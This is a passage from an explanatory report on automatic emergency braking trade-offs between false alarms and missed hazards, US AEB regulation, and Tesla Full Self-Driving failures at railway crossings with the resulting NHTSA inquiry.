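Carmakers have reasons to set the threshold higher than that. In a Level 2 car, a miss causes a crash only if the driver also fails to brake. If drivers caught 99 of every 100 misses, a miss would on average be only 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 11, or about 9%. That would be far too high for a driver who is not watching the road. Besides risking a rear-end crash, false alarms may also annoy drivers enough that they stop using the system.

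Speed complicates the choice because both braking suddenly for a false alarm and hitting a stopped truck are more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park. Ford chose to make its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at motorway speed, which in effect sets the threshold so high that no evidence of a stationary vehicle will make it brake.

Other crashes have little to do with the threshold. In Philadelphia, Ford's system gave the stopped Elantra a confidence of 0 up to the impact, so requiring less confidence for emergency braking would not have helped. The formula also needs a true probability, so developers first have to check how often detections with a given confidence score are correct.

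### Why rare hazards make false alarms common

Stopped vehicles in the lane are rare, while harmless things that resemble obstacles are everywhere. Even an accurate system can therefore brake for nothing more often than for a real hazard. The following figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not measurements:

- The car meets one real stopped vehicle every 50,000 km.
- It meets one harmless but ambiguous pattern, such as a dark shadow, every kilometre.
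- The system detects 99% of the real vehicles.
- It brakes for one in every 10,000 harmless patterns.

Over 50,000 km, the car encounters 50,000 harmless patterns and brakes for five of them. It also encounters one real stopped vehicle, for which it brakes with a probability of 0.99. Only about 17% of all brakings are therefore justified. Someone who drives 20,000 km a year would experience a false braking every six months, but would need the system for a real stopped vehicle only once every two and a half years.

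Reducing the false-alarm rate tenfold, to one in 100,000 patterns, would result in about two true brakings for each false one. Improving detection from 99% to 99.9% would prevent nine out of ten misses, but there would still be five false brakings for each true one.

The method used to lower the false-alarm rate also matters. The table compares the original system with two that have the lower rate. One has a higher threshold, which is assumed to reduce detection to 90%. The other has better sensing and still detects 99%.

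| System (assumed figures) | Vehicles missed per million km | False brakings per million km |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 100 |
| Higher threshold | 2 | 10 |
| Better sensing | 0.2 | 10 |

The higher threshold avoids 90 false brakings but adds 1.8 misses, so it is better only if a miss does less than 50 times the harm of a false braking. Better sensing reduces false brakings without adding misses.

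The same arithmetic can mislead researchers interpreting test results. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system in which a camera must confirm each possible obstacle flagged by the radar. At the chosen threshold, the camera confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles. About 77% of its confirmations were correct by day, but only 27% were correct in the evening. The paper attributes the drop to street lighting and reflective surfaces.

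The counts implied by the paper's percentages suggest another explanation: the evening cases included fewer real obstacles. Real obstacles made up 145 of the 225 daytime cases but only 14 of the 92 evening cases. The system was no more prone to false alarms in the evening, since the camera wrongly confirmed about half of the harmless cases in every condition (42 of 80 by day and 38 of 78 in the evening).

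### Waiting for more frames

Software can reduce false alarms with a persistence rule, which makes the car brake only after an obstacle has appeared in a set number of consecutive frames. With a camera recording 36 frames a second, waiting for 10 frames takes 0.28 seconds. A car at 29 metres per second (65 mph) travels 8 metres in that time.

The delay grows quickly if the detection flickers, because each missed frame restarts the count. If the detector finds the obstacle in a random 90% of frames, a run of ten takes 19 frames on average, or about half a second. At 70% it takes about 115 frames, or 3.2 seconds. The car travels 92 metres in that time, well over the 60 metres it needs for a hard stop. Flashing lights could also restart the count by making the detector's confidence swing. Requiring eight detections in any ten frames would allow for short gaps, but would also cause more false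 alarms.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated both missed hazards and false alarms by feeding false information to the cruise control and emergency braking of a car with lidar. Without the false information, the car had no collisions in 720 runs and made emergency stops only for real hazards.

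When researchers inserted a phantom obstacle, the car braked in 41.8% of highway runs. In 72.6% of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. None of the runs ended in a collision, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the time gap between vehicles dropped below 1.2 seconds immediately after the braking, although the cruise control was set to keep at least 1.8 seconds. Requiring the obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7%.

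The researchers also made the vehicle ahead disappear from the car's detections. If the gap lasted more than 0.4 seconds, the software treated the returning vehicle as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The car crashed in 27.3% of these highway runs. A safeguard that slowed the car whenever detections became unstable reduced the crash rate to 9.4% but increased travel time by 6.8%.

With all the safeguards on, collisions fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%. Missed hazards and false alarms can therefore both be reduced, at least when the original software handles brief errors badly. The study does not report how the three-frame rule alone affects braking for real hazards. The errors it tested imitate deliberate attacks on the lidar, so the 41.8% measures how the car responds to a phantom, not how often phantoms appear on real roads.

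Persistence rules are less useful against an error that lasts. A shadow across the road can look the same in every frame for several seconds, long enough to pass a test of three or ten frames.

### A last-resort brake in simulation

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup braking system for automated vehicles. It has its own lidar and monitors only the corridor that the vehicle's body will sweep as it follows its planned path. The system brakes if an object blocks the corridor or a collision is becoming hard to avoid. The lidar scans ten times a second, and in most cases two or three consecutive scans must confirm the danger before the system brakes.

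The team tested the braking decision in two sets of 200,000 simulated encounters at 3 to 30 km/h. In the first set, in which a vehicle ahead braked, the backup failed to brake in 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, or 0.05%. All 75 were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, in which the measures of urgency stayed below their thresholds until contact.

The false-alarm rate from this set is very unreliable because only 18 of the 200,000 encounters would have ended without a collision if the car had not braked. The backup braked in four of those 18, or 22%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 48%. A system that braked in every encounter would have missed nothing, so the 0.05% miss rate is little evidence of how well this one distinguishes dangerous encounters from safe ones.

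In the second, more informative set, a small object about the size of a pedestrian crossed the vehicle's path. The backup braked in 799 of the 71,497 harmless encounters (1.12%), but missed 24.2% of the avoidable collisions. Pan and colleagues accept this balance because the vehicle's main system is supposed to handle most crossings first.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.12% could be too high for ordinary driving. A car that met one such harmless crossing every kilometre would brake unnecessarily about every 90 km. Real crossings are probably easier on average, because the simulated objects all reached the middle of the corridor within three seconds of the vehicle. But the simulation contained only one object at a time, which made the task easier than on a busy street.

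### Braking earlier and more gently

The calculations so far assume that a car brakes either fully or not at all. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, wrote that a false emergency stop is so frightening and dangerous that makers tune AEB for an extremely low false-alarm rate and accept more misses. They proposed automatic preventive braking instead, which starts as soon as the distance to the vehicle ahead becomes unsafe and builds up gradually.

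Gentler braking lowers $C_{\text{false}}$, which lowers the threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold was 9%. A response that did a tenth of the harm when mistaken, but prevented as much harm when right, would have a threshold of about 1%. The car could start slowing on weak evidence and brake hard only if the evidence became stronger.

Even a little early braking helps. Suppose a car travelling at 29 metres per second is 81 metres from a stopped truck and its system needs one more second to confirm the detection. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² during that second and then at 7 m/s², it stops just short of the truck. If it starts braking only after that second, at 7 m/s², it hits the truck at about 24 mph. If the detected object turns out to be a shadow, the early braking will have slowed the car by 2 metres per second, and the gap to a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will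 have shrunk by 3 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues forecast that their system would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, assuming that sensing and other failures would occur in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations. Sensing failures matter because a car cannot brake early for a stopped truck that it detects only at the last second.

Later complaints support part of the argument. NHTSA identified no collisions among the thousands of mostly moderate slowdowns that Tesla owners reported, whereas some Honda owners alleged crashes after false emergency braking. But the Mobileye researchers also expected most drivers to accept mild interventions, and many Tesla drivers did not accept unexplained ones. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla's cruise control is a different system and some of its slowdowns may have been severe.

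US regulation took another route. Instead of requiring earlier preventive braking, it set stricter tests for emergency braking.

### The US emergency-braking standard

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, covers both kinds of error. The car must avoid any contact with a stopped or slower vehicle on the test track, and it must not brake hard in two harmless situations. In one, it drives over the steel trench plate described earlier, and in the other, it drives between two parked test vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Both false-activation tests take place at 80 km/h in daylight, with and without the driver braking, according to eCFR.

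Both tests allow up to 0.25 g of added braking, so a car could brake gently for the plate and still pass.

These tests exclude most of the suspected causes of phantom braking. The car drives in a straight line on a track without bridges or overhead signs. Apart from the test vehicles, nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of its path, which rules out most roadside shadows. Testers may not drive towards or away from a low sun. A system that brakes falsely for one pattern in 10,000 would also be very unlikely to do so in a handful of test runs.

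Carmakers and suppliers objected that the no-contact requirement would force cars to brake before the danger was certain, causing more false alarms. Honda gave the example of a road that curves left with a vehicle parked on the right, straight ahead of the car but outside its path. NHTSA (2024) replied in the final rule that it did not expect false activation in "well-designed systems". It argued that a system that could detect the shape of the road would not brake for the parked vehicle, and that manufacturers could also add redundant systems.

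NHTSA tested six cars from model year 2023. One avoided contact in at least one run of every required test with a vehicle ahead. This shows that the required braking was possible, but not that the car could repeat it reliably or how often it would brake unnecessarily on public roads. The agency said it would monitor complaints about false activation and that manufacturers were responsible for fixing any resulting defects.

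The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts the change.

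NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results support the carmakers' doubts about meeting the deadline, but not necessarily their prediction of more false alarms. NHTSA has now asked for data on false braking and its risks, so it evidently considers that question open.

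Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). Most new cars would still have AEB during the delay, because twenty manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The standard would set how well those systems have to work.

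### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Engineers can plot the share of real hazards a detector catches against the share of harmless patterns that set it off. Each threshold gives one point, and the points form a curve. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve, so catching more hazards means accepting more false alarms. This trade-off is unavoidable for a given detector, but better sensors or software can move the whole curve, so that the system catches more hazards without raising more false alarms.

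A system that tolerates more false alarms is easy to mistake for one that distinguishes hazards better. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) describes software that predicts when a robot's navigation will fail. Giving more weight to costly failures raised the share of severe failures it caught from 85.1% to 98.5%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 14.3% to 33.3%. Much of the gain came from tolerating more false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, a more elaborate version of the method caught 98.6% of severe failures and a simpler one caught 98.4%.

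Adding a second sensor can reduce false alarms with less loss of detection than raising the first sensor's threshold. Suppose a camera detects 99% of stopped vehicles and reacts falsely to 1% of harmless patterns. If its scores for vehicles and for harmless patterns follow bell curves of equal width, raising its threshold until false alarms fall to 1 in 10,000 would reduce detection to about 82%. Suppose instead that the camera keeps its original threshold and the car brakes only if a radar with the same error rates agrees. If the two sensors err independently, false alarms also fall to 1 in 10,000, but detection falls only to 98%.

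This advantage depends on the quality of both sensors. If the radar software ignores half of all stopped vehicles, a car that requires both sensors to agree cannot detect more than half of them, however good its camera is. The advantage also shrinks when the same conditions mislead both sensors, as when a bridge casts a dark shadow and returns a strong radar echo.

Better prediction of the car's path can help without a new sensor. Pan and colleagues put an obstacle at the edge of the path in simulated drives, most of them around tight bends, and compared three ways of drawing the monitored area. A simple parallelogram eventually included the obstacle every time, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1% of trials. A strip based on the path of the rear corners missed the obstacle in 57.7% of trials. A corridor that followed the whole body of the vehicle detected every obstacle in time.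 However, the car was on a collision course in every trial, so the comparison did not measure false alarms.

An entry in a simulated driving competition shows how errors in path geometry cause false alarms. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports that the first version of its emergency brake reacted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions. It also reacted in 29 of 46 runs that needed no emergency braking. Cars parked at the kerb caused most of these false alarms. The detector drew a rectangle around each car, and when the car was at an angle to the camera, the bottom corners stuck out past the wheels into the planned path. A higher threshold would have hidden some of these errors, but narrowing the bottom of the rectangle, which the team's settings allowed, addresses their cause.

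The competition's scoring also affected how much false braking was worth accepting. It did not penalise a car for being hit from behind, and a car could earn full marks for progress after covering 80% of the reference distance, so unnecessary braking had little effect on the team's score. On a public road, the same system would need a higher threshold for braking, because a rear-end collision can hurt the people in the car behind.

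## Failures at railway crossings

Driver-assistance systems fail at railway crossings in four main ways. They do not respond to the warning lights or gates, they stop the car on the tracks, they steer it along the tracks as if these were a road, or they do not detect the train. The car may have to stop even when the lane ahead is empty, so the software has to apply a traffic rule as well as detect obstacles.

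An active crossing has lights, bells or gates that operate when a train approaches. A passive crossing has only signs and road markings, so drivers must look for trains themselves. In the United States, about 2,000 accidents a year at crossings kill some 250 people and injure 950, according to Neumeister, Polinori and Sanchez-Badillo's *Automated Vehicles at Highway-Rail Grade Crossings* (2018), a study by the research institute Battelle for the Federal Railroad Administration. The casualty figures come from 2011 statistics and cover every kind of road vehicle. The study attributes most of the accidents to human error, so the totals give a sense of how dangerous crossings are but can't be used to judge driver assistance.

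### How a crossing differs from a traffic light

A US railway crossing signal has two red lamps side by side that flash alternately, each 35 to 65 times a minute. A single picture typically shows one lit lamp next to a dark one, so software has to compare pictures over a full cycle of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to be sure of the pattern. Because Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) responds to traffic lights, its users might expect it to treat a crossing signal in the same way.

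A flashing red light also means something different at a railway crossing than at a road junction, where it works like a stop sign and drivers stop, then go when the way is clear. Software that applied the junction rule at a crossing could stop, find the track empty and drive on while an approaching train was still out of sight.

A crossing signal also has no green light. It is dark both when no train is coming and when the power has failed, so a camera cannot tell an open crossing from one whose signal is broken. A dark traffic light, by contrast, is a sign of a fault, because a working one always shows some colour. Neumeister and colleagues included dead warning lights in a list of difficult situations that they discussed with experts from the railway and vehicle industries.

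A crossing gate is hard to detect. Its arm is only about 10 centimetres deep, which is about 6 pixels at 40 metres in a camera with 40 pixels per degree. An arm made of wood or fibreglass also reflects little radar energy. A raised arm looks like a roadside pole, and a falling one passes through every angle between upright and lowered, so software that recognises only lowered arms would react late. Most US states forbid driving through, around or under a gate while it is closed or moving, so a car should already be stopping when the arm starts to fall.

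### An approach at 23 mph

US federal regulations require the warning to start at least 20 seconds before a through train reaches the crossing. Under the national standard for road signs and signals, the gate starts to fall at least 3 seconds after the lights begin to flash and is fully down at least 5 seconds before the train arrives.

The table applies these minimum times to an imaginary car travelling at a steady 23 mph (10.3 metres per second), the speed of a Tesla that hit a lowered gate in California in March 2026. The car would reach the stop line just as the train reached the crossing.

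| Seconds before the train | Crossing | Car's distance from the stop line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Lights start to flash | 206 m |
| 17 | Gate may start to fall | 175 m |
| 5 | Gate is down by now | 51 m |
| 1.7 | Gate down, lights flashing | 18 m, the last point for gentle braking (3 m/s²) |
| 0.7 | Gate down, lights flashing | 8 m, the last point for hard braking (7 m/s²) |

This car drives 188 metres with the lights flashing before it has to brake. If the software needed 1.7 seconds to recognise the flashing pattern, the car would cover only 18 of those metres in that time. In a town, a bend or a bus may hide the signal for much of the approach, but a clear view from 40 metres away would still be enough.

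A car already close to the stop line when the lights start may be unable to stop before it. With the same 1.7-second delay followed by hard braking, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so a car nearer than that should carry on. It passes the stop line within 2.5 seconds, before the gate moves. If it then needs another 15 metres for its rear to clear a single track, it is off the crossing within 4 seconds, when the train is still 16 seconds away.

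At 23 mph, every car has time to stop or to get across, as long as the signal is visible and the road beyond the track is clear. The train's driver can do little to help, because a train at 60 mph is about 540 metres away when the lights start, and a loaded freight train cannot stop in that distance.

### What each failure involves

| Failure | What the system has to perceive | The rule it has to apply |
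|---|---|---|
| Ignoring lights or gates | Alternating red lights; a thin arm, lowered or moving | Stop at the line and stay there until the warning ends |
| Stopping on the tracks | The position of the rails and the free space beyond them | Enter only if the whole car will fit on the far side |
| Turning onto the tracks | The difference between a railway and a road | Never drive along a railway, even if the route seems to turn there |
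| Missing the train | A train approaching from the side or already blocking the road | Give way to a train whether or not a signal is working |

Adaptive cruise control may stop a car on the tracks even when it works as intended, because it stops a short distance behind the vehicle ahead regardless of location. Suppose the vehicle ahead stops with its rear bumper 5 metres beyond the far rail, and the system leaves a gap of 2.5 metres. A car 4.7 metres long then stands across the track, with its tail 2.2 metres short of the far rail. For its tail to clear that rail by 2 metres, the car has to wait until the vehicle ahead is at least 9.2 metres beyond the rail. The software has to predict whether there will be enough room before the car enters the crossing. A steep slope, another of the situations on Battelle's list, can hide the queue on the other side.

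Human drivers also make the mistake of stopping on railway tracks. *California Rail Safety Month Kicks off With Freight Train Press Ride-Along* (Rudick, 2026) includes a picture of a driver who had stopped on the tracks in San Jose on the day a special train carried journalists there to publicise rail safety.

In *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn*, Baio (2025) quotes a Tesla owner who described a case on Reddit. A traffic light at the crossing was green, and FSD followed the car ahead onto the tracks. The crossing then closed, and FSD stopped on the tracks with a train coming. The owner's partner had to reverse the car into the gate that had come down behind it.

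FSD may have stopped because of the car ahead. It may also have stopped for the red lights, which would be correct before the stop line but not on the track, since many crossings have lamps on the far side that face approaching drivers. A rule to stop for flashing red lights needs an exception saying that a car already past the stop line should drive off the track.

Turning onto the tracks is partly a navigation error. If a side street runs parallel to the railway 15 metres beyond it, a car travelling at 23 mph that starts its turn 1.5 seconds early will turn onto the rails. The camera should prevent this, because sleepers and gravel look unlike asphalt. At the crossing itself, however, the road surface is often level with the rails, which are two long, parallel, shiny lines. Lane-detection software has mistaken strips of sunlight for painted lines, so it could conceivably mistake rails for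 them, although rails are only 1.4 metres apart and a US lane is usually more than twice as wide.

An approaching train is hard to detect for a geometric reason. Suppose the road and the railway cross at a right angle, and the car and the train move at steady speeds that will bring them to the crossing together. The direction of the train, measured from straight ahead of the car, is then an angle $\varphi$ given by

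$$\tan\varphi = \frac{v_{\text{train}}}{v_{\text{car}}}$$

For a train at 60 mph and a car at 23 mph, $\varphi$ is 69 degrees. A forward camera with a 120-degree view covers only 60 degrees to each side, so it would never show the train. A side camera could, if no trees or buildings were in the way. But the angle stays the same during the approach, so the train's image grows without moving across the picture, and software that looks for sideways movement would have little to detect. The experts Battelle consulted agreed that an automated vehicle has difficulty predicting a collision when it is moving itself or when the other object is fast.

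Radar may discount a train even when it already fills the crossing. Because the train moves across the road, the radar measures the part straight ahead as closing at the car's own speed, as it would a stationary object such as a bridge or a parked truck. Cameras have difficulty because empty flat wagons are low and the road on the far side is visible through the gaps between wagons.

### The evidence from Tesla's cars

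NBC News published the broadest investigation in September 2025. Its reporters interviewed six Tesla drivers who had experienced problems with FSD at crossings, four of whom provided video. They found seven more videos from June 2023 onwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* (2026) adds that NBC found over 40 accounts of such problems on social media.

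Italo Frigoli, who drives a Model Y in Texas, told NBC that his car had approached a crossing with flashing lights and descending gates as if it were going to drive through them, until he "slammed on the brakes". NBC reviewed a video that supported his account, then went back to a crossing with him. SlashGear's *These Tesla Drivers Claim Their 'Full Self Driving' EVs Tried To Drive* reports that the car moved towards the tracks as the arms came down, and Frigoli had to brake hard again. Newser's *Drivers Say Self-Driving Teslas Struggle at Railroad Crossings* (2025) also describes the second failure. This repeat test was the most useful part of the investigation because it makes it unlikely that the first failure was a freak event or an invention.

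The car-news site Carscoops objected that in NBC's video the crossing had only just activated and the arms were less than halfway down, which could explain why the car had not yet stopped. The objection has some merit, because a driver who brakes early cannot know what the car would have done. At 23 mph, the car could have started braking as late as 18 metres from the line and still stopped gently.

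The lights are the signal to stop, and they start flashing before the gate moves. If the arm starts to fall three seconds after the lights come on and takes ten seconds to come down, the lights have been flashing for 3 to 8 seconds when the arm is partly down but not yet halfway. A car at 23 mph travels 31 to 82 metres in that time. Whether Frigoli's car could still have stopped before the gate depends on its speed and its distance from the line when he braked. The car alarmed an attentive driver twice in the test, but that does not prove that it would have hit the gate both times.

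On March 8, 2026, Laushi Liu posted dashcam footage of a Model 3 on FSD driving at 23 mph through crossing gates that had just come down in West Covina, near Los Angeles. Electrek saw no sign in the footage that the car slowed for the gates, and Liu apparently pressed the brake at about the moment of impact, too late to stop the car. With the gate timing assumed above, the lights would have been flashing for about 13 seconds, long enough for the car to travel 134 metres at that speed. The actual timing at that crossing could differ, and Electrek had not confirmed which version of FSD the car was using.

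Electrek found the failure particularly worrying because the arms were at roughly the height of the car's front cameras. But that height may make an arm's distance harder to judge, though this does not excuse missing the flashing lights. A level camera shows any object at its own height on the horizon line, at any distance. Software that estimates distance from where an object meets the road could not use that method on an arm in mid-air. The arm looks thicker as the car approaches, but at 23 mph it grows only from about 6 to 8 pixels in the first second after the car is 40 metres away.

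In late August 2026, the motoring journalist Lei Xing posted video of a similar approach at 9 mph. The lights were flashing and the train was visible and audible. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* that FSD slowed but then tried to cross, and Xing braked. At 9 mph, a car can stop gently in less than 3 metres, so it is hard to rule out that FSD would have stopped at the last moment, but a driver could not reasonably have waited to find out.

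The car was running version 14.3.7, the newest at the time. In its notes for version 14.3, Tesla had claimed better handling of "rare and unusual objects extending, hanging, or leaning into the vehicle path". Lambert argues that this should cover a lowered gate or a moving train. It might, but a car that is better at detecting objects in its path would not necessarily stop for a train that has not yet entered that path.

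凤凰网's *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, describes another case from Texas. In April 2026, a Tesla broke through a gate seconds before a train arrived. Its owner accelerated across the tracks to escape, and the broken arm hit a window. An Ohio driver had reported a similar crash in May 2024. According to a letter from two US senators published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), his car drove through a gate and skidded off the road near the train, although the signals had been flashing for several seconds.

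The one collision with a train is among the less certain cases. On June 14, 2025, a train hit a Model 3 in Sinking Spring, Pennsylvania, after everyone inside had got out. According to Carscoops, the driver reportedly blamed FSD. Jalopnik's *Tesla In 'Self-Drive Mode' Hit By Train After Turning Onto Train Tracks* quotes the local fire commissioner as saying that the car "was in self-drive mode when it happened", but he presumably heard this from the people in the car.

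Accounts of what the car did also differ. Al-Sibai's *Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Causes It to Get Hit by Train* cites a local broadcaster's report that the car turned left onto the tracks. Electrek's *Tesla on 'self-driving' gets stuck on train track and hit by train* cites fire alerts that describe it driving around a barrier and getting stuck. The train reportedly snapped off only a side mirror. Without data from the car, the case shows that a Tesla ended up on the tracks, but not that the software steered it there.

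Together, the videos leave little doubt that FSD sometimes fails to stop for an active crossing, and that it did so over several years and software versions. They don't show how often this happens, because people post near misses and seldom film a car that stops properly. Baio did find owners who said their cars detected crossings, and more people praising the system online than complaining about it. That praise is no better a measure, since most trips over a crossing are made with no train nearby, when the system is right to do nothing.

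The cause is also unknown. FSD may have failed to detect the lights, or detected them without treating them as a signal to stop. Xing's car slowed down, which might mean that it had recognised something, but a car may also slow for the surface instead of the signal. One owner quoted by Baio said that his Model Y slowed at one bumpy crossing but drove straight over a rougher one. If a single neural network is trained to drive on recordings of human drivers, there may be no separate rule about crossings to inspect. Its training data would include far more recordings of cars driving over open crossings than of cars waiting at closed ones.

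The Independent asked Tesla for comment, but Baio's article contains no reply. It quotes the company's standing position that FSD's features need "active driver supervision" and do not make the car autonomous. That position makes the driver responsible for stopping but does not explain why the car kept going.

The reported failures mostly involve Teslas, but this is not good evidence that other makers' systems would do better. Motorways pass over or under railways, so a system that works only on motorways, such as the hands-free mode of Ford's BlueCruise, would not normally be in use at a crossing. Ordinary cruise control and lane centring work on other roads but generally do not respond to traffic signals, so drivers have less reason to expect them to stop. Tesla's FSD is unusual in being meant to handle the whole trip.

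Failures at crossings matter more when nobody is at the wheel. In a video posted in July 2025, a person testing Tesla's robotaxi service said an employee in the front seat had to intervene at a crossing, according to Bloomberg Law. The experts in Battelle's study agreed that highly automated vehicles should never rely on passengers.

### The senators' letter and NHTSA's inquiry

NHTSA told NBC in September 2025 that it knew of the incidents and had been in touch with Tesla. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal called this response "deeply insufficient" in their letter of September 29. They urged the agency to open a formal investigation into FSD at crossings, to consider restricting the system to the roads and weather it was designed for, and to make Tesla rename the system.

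Eight days later, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 of the 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, described in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency cites owners' complaints, crash reports and media reports as its reasons, and does not mention the letter. The evaluation was based on 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. The agency named the approach to a railway crossing only as an example of other situations it would examine, and did not specify how many of the 58 incidents, if any, happened at one.

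NHTSA made railway crossings a more definite part of the case on December 3, 2025, when its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) included violations of signals, signs and markings at crossings in the definition of the alleged defect. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. It asked Tesla to mark every incident that occurred at a crossing, which would give the first official count.

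The agency also asked how FSD perceives, classifies and responds to crossings, and what it does when its map and sensor data conflict. For each crash, Tesla must supply a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. At a crossing with the minimum warning time, the timeline would include the moment the lights began to flash. It might show whether the software missed the signal or classified it correctly but still planned to continue.

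NHTSA also asked for the number of miles driven with FSD on, but not for the number of closed crossings the cars had reached. It could therefore calculate crossing failures per million miles, but not the share of closed crossings at which FSD failed.

In January 2026 Tesla asked NHTSA for more time, saying that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Many of the records the search returned were unrelated, so the total is not a count of violations. Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions about each incident at a rate of ten incidents a week. NHTSA moved the deadline from January 19 to February 23, and Electrek reports a second extension to March 9, the day after Liu posted his video.

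Electrek still listed the inquiry into traffic violations as a preliminary evaluation in March 2026, and no later upgrade or closure has been found. NHTSA's eight-month target for such evaluations passed in June 2026. Some news coverage overstates how far the inquiry has advanced. 凤凰网 describes the 58 incidents as accidents and the inquiry as one step away from a recall demand. The second description would better fit the separate inquiry into FSD in poor visibility, which NHTSA upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026.

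### Maps and crossings that broadcast their state

A car can use a map as well as its cameras to find a crossing. Railways rarely move, so the map can store the position of each crossing, its stop lines and its signs. The software can then look for the signals in the right place and rule out a turn onto the tracks. A map is especially helpful when low sun hides a sign or snow covers the stop line, but it cannot show whether a train is coming.

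A system with a map could stop at every crossing before going on, as US school buses do, even if it recognised signals badly. However, it would stop unnecessarily at open crossings, and the driver behind might not expect it. The car could also hand control back to the driver well before the crossing, or choose a route that avoids it. Battelle's experts thought that makers might exclude difficult crossings from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work.

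Radio could supply the missing information about the train. An active crossing has equipment on the track that detects a train and switches on the lights. A transmitter connected to this equipment could broadcast that the crossing is closed, and a car receiving the message could check its own speed and distance from the crossing, then warn the driver or brake. The car could receive the message even if glare, fog or a bus in front hid the lamps. Battelle has developed a proof of concept for such a violation warning. A passive crossing has no train-detection equipment, so the train itself would have to broadcast its position and speed.

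In their 2018 study, Neumeister and colleagues set out four things an automated vehicle has to do at any crossing:

1. Detect that there is a crossing ahead.
2. Identify whether it is active or passive.
3. Receive any information that the crossing, the train or queuing vehicles broadcast.
4. Identify where to stop.

The team built eleven scenarios from these steps, at first leaving out bad weather and obstructed views to keep them simple. They discussed six of the scenarios with specialists in a 90-minute workshop in April 2018. In later meetings they added complications such as a train of flat wagons, a railway that crosses the road at a sharp angle and a crossing whose transmitter has failed. The study surveyed expert opinion about highly automated vehicles and did not test how cars perform. Many of its points apply equally to Level 2 systems, which have to recognise the same crossings.

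The specialists agreed that a vehicle should combine several sources of information rather than depend on one. Cameras can be misled. The researchers cite an automated vehicle that mistook a red balloon in front of a traffic light for a red light. Radio silence is ambiguous, because a car that receives no message could be approaching an open crossing, one with a broken transmitter or one that never had a transmitter. Designers could reduce the ambiguity by making equipped crossings broadcast all the time, even when open, and by marking them on the map. The car would then treat silence at a marked crossing as a fault and stop.

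Railway companies are the larger obstacle. Their representatives were reluctant to let trains or trackside equipment broadcast to cars because of concerns about safety and liability. The researchers concluded that the companies were unlikely to share train data unless a thorough analysis showed that doing so would improve safety. A new system could solve one problem but introduce others, such as a false "open" message, which could be worse than no message if drivers or software came to trust the broadcast. The researchers also found that makers of automated vehicles were not focusing on crossings at the time.

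Even a perfect broadcast would prevent only some of the failures. It would warn a car of an approaching train, and a map would keep the car off the rails, but neither would stop it from following a queue onto an open crossing and getting stuck there when the lights began to flash. To avoid this, the car has to measure the space on the far side and wait until there is enough.

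## Whether the driver can catch the error

Carmakers rely on the driver to correct all these failures. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that "the driver is the operator of the vehicle" whenever automatic steering is on. The driver must keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road, and steer or brake when necessary.

The argument has three premises: drivers know they have to supervise, can see the hazard, and have time to act. If all three are true, a hazard that the software misses causes a crash only when the driver neglects to supervise. The argument also has an unstated premise, that people can keep watching the road closely while a car drives itself well for hours.

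### Eleven drivers who did not react

NHTSA examined sixteen crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes. In those with video, the scene was visible for eight seconds on average, so most drivers could have seen the hazard in time to brake. In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the steering wheel before impact, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before it.

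At 65 mph, those three seconds cover nearly all the time between the last chance to stop gently and the last chance to stop by braking hard. The first comes about 4.8 seconds before impact (braking at 3 m/s²), and the second about 2.1 seconds before (at 7 m/s²). NHTSA does not give the cars' speeds, so this comparison is only approximate.

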